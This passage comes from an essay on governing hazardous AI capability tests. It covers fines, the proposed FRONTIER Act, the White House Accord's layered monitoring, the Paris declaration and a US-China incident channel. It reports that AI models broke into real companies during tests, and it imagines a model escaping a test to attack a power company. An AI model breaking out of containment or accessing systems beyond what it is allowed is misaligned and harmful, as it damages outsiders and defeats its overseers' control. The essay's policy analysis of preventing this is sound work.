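The fine would deter the dangerous version of the test but not the safer one, so the developer could still get the information by improving containment. This is the main advantage of penalising accidents instead of banning tests. But if the government learns of only half of the accidents, it would have to double the fine to have the same effect. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation seems too low to influence a company that spends billions on its models. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

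If an accident could do more damage than the company could pay for, a fine won't be enough, so a government has a stronger reason to require approval before the test.

The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. One of its sponsors, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined bill could reach the House floor in December. According to the office of his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then have fewer sets of rules to follow, but if the federal rules were weak, states could do less to make up for them.

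### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams check the monitoring, outside auditors also check it, and an independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

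On 3 December, the administration met the six companies to set dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

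The controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording describes the 2026 break-ins better than much of the legislation does. If the auditors inspect sandboxes and monitoring before a cyber test, the Accord could directly reduce the chance of an accident. But the Accord refers to controls during training and deployment, and a company could argue that a capability test is neither. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) also reported that the parties had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

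The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that misses a deadline may face only bad publicity. The deadlines still make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. They would be more useful if the companies also had to publish the auditors' main findings.

### Can countries agree?

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers. The meeting produced a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

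ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, especially for risks of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would build on the work of the international network of testing institutes. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting the models down. The signatories also promised better warnings about serious incidents, and governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

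They also plan a public collection of test results in a standard format. This could help developers avoid repeating tests, but it will exclude sensitive results. Results of hazardous tests are often sensitive, so the collection may omit the ones developers most need to share. A confidential version for approved testers would help more.

BetaKit reports that six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign. The US Treasury secretary also took part. The newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official representatives of the European Union.

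The declaration's promises on liability and whistleblowers need national laws, and the six countries that signed can't write those laws for the United States or China, which did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own promises, which apply regardless of what the US government does, but BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce them. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, although common incident reports and test formats would be useful even without penalties.

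The United States has taken a different approach with China. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in September, it announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported, with the next exchange due by November. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the American government. A quick warning through this channel could prevent retaliation and help the company stop the model.

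Such a channel could limit the damage from an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to hold back from a test, and it could make testing more attractive. In the earlier example, halving the damage would turn a test with a 10 per cent chance of an accident from an expected net loss of 38 into an expected net gain of 12. The developer would be right to run the test if the channel worked that well, but would be making a serious mistake if officials hesitated to admit an accident to a rival. Developers shouldn't count on this benefit until the two governments have shown that they will use the channel promptly.

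More than 1,200 employees of AI companies want governments to go further. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter requests the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause. The signatories want this ability because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

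Several signatories have doubts about what they signed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

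The letter is about research in general, but some of the same tools could support an agreement on hazardous tests. For example, inspectors who could verify that a data centre had stopped training a model might also be able to check whether it was running a forbidden test. Detecting a test would probably be harder, because a test can use much less computing power than training and is easier to hide among ordinary work.

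### The case against government action

In September, President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". He has since praised the Accord's approach as "tremendous self-policing".

Governments have reason to regulate hazardous tests even if AI never takes over the world. Models have already broken into real companies during tests, and the developers responsible have admitted it. Developers that police themselves also have too little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders.

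Ferguson suspects instead that large developers want rules to keep out competitors. His argument is hard to reconcile with Trump's, since a rule that would bankrupt an industry's leaders would not protect them. But Ferguson's concern is more serious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for a competition exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a rival can release its model.

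Even a fair rule can favour large companies. If a secure sandbox costs 50 to build, a developer that runs 50 tests in it pays 1 per test, but a newcomer that needs only one test pays the full 50. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by varying its requirements with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company can download a powerful model and run a hazardous test on it, so an exemption based only on size would miss some hazardous tests. A government could instead let small developers use a secure public testing facility at a low price.

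Concern about protecting large companies is a good reason to oppose a broad exemption that would let them decide together when to release products. It is a much weaker reason to oppose requiring a developer to check its sandbox, watch a test live and report break-ins. Rivals can meet those requirements without the leading companies' permission, and the requirements mainly benefit people outside the industry.

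Detailed rules can also become obsolete. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. A list of required tests is especially likely to become outdated, because a test that is difficult for today's models may reveal nothing about the next ones. Rules about containment should last longer, although the right way to contain a model will change too. A law could set the aim and let a regulator update the technical requirements.

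Opponents of new rules can also argue that existing law is enough. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says AI is not exempt from existing laws. The FTC is investigating several developers, a White House task force is considering how to apply current liability laws to AI companies, and California is suing OpenAI. If courts made developers pay for the harm their tests cause, damages could have much the same effect as the fine in the example, without a new regulator.

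But victims can sue only if they know that they have been attacked, and the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the attacks. Existing law would therefore work much better if developers had a duty to look for such accidents and tell the victims.
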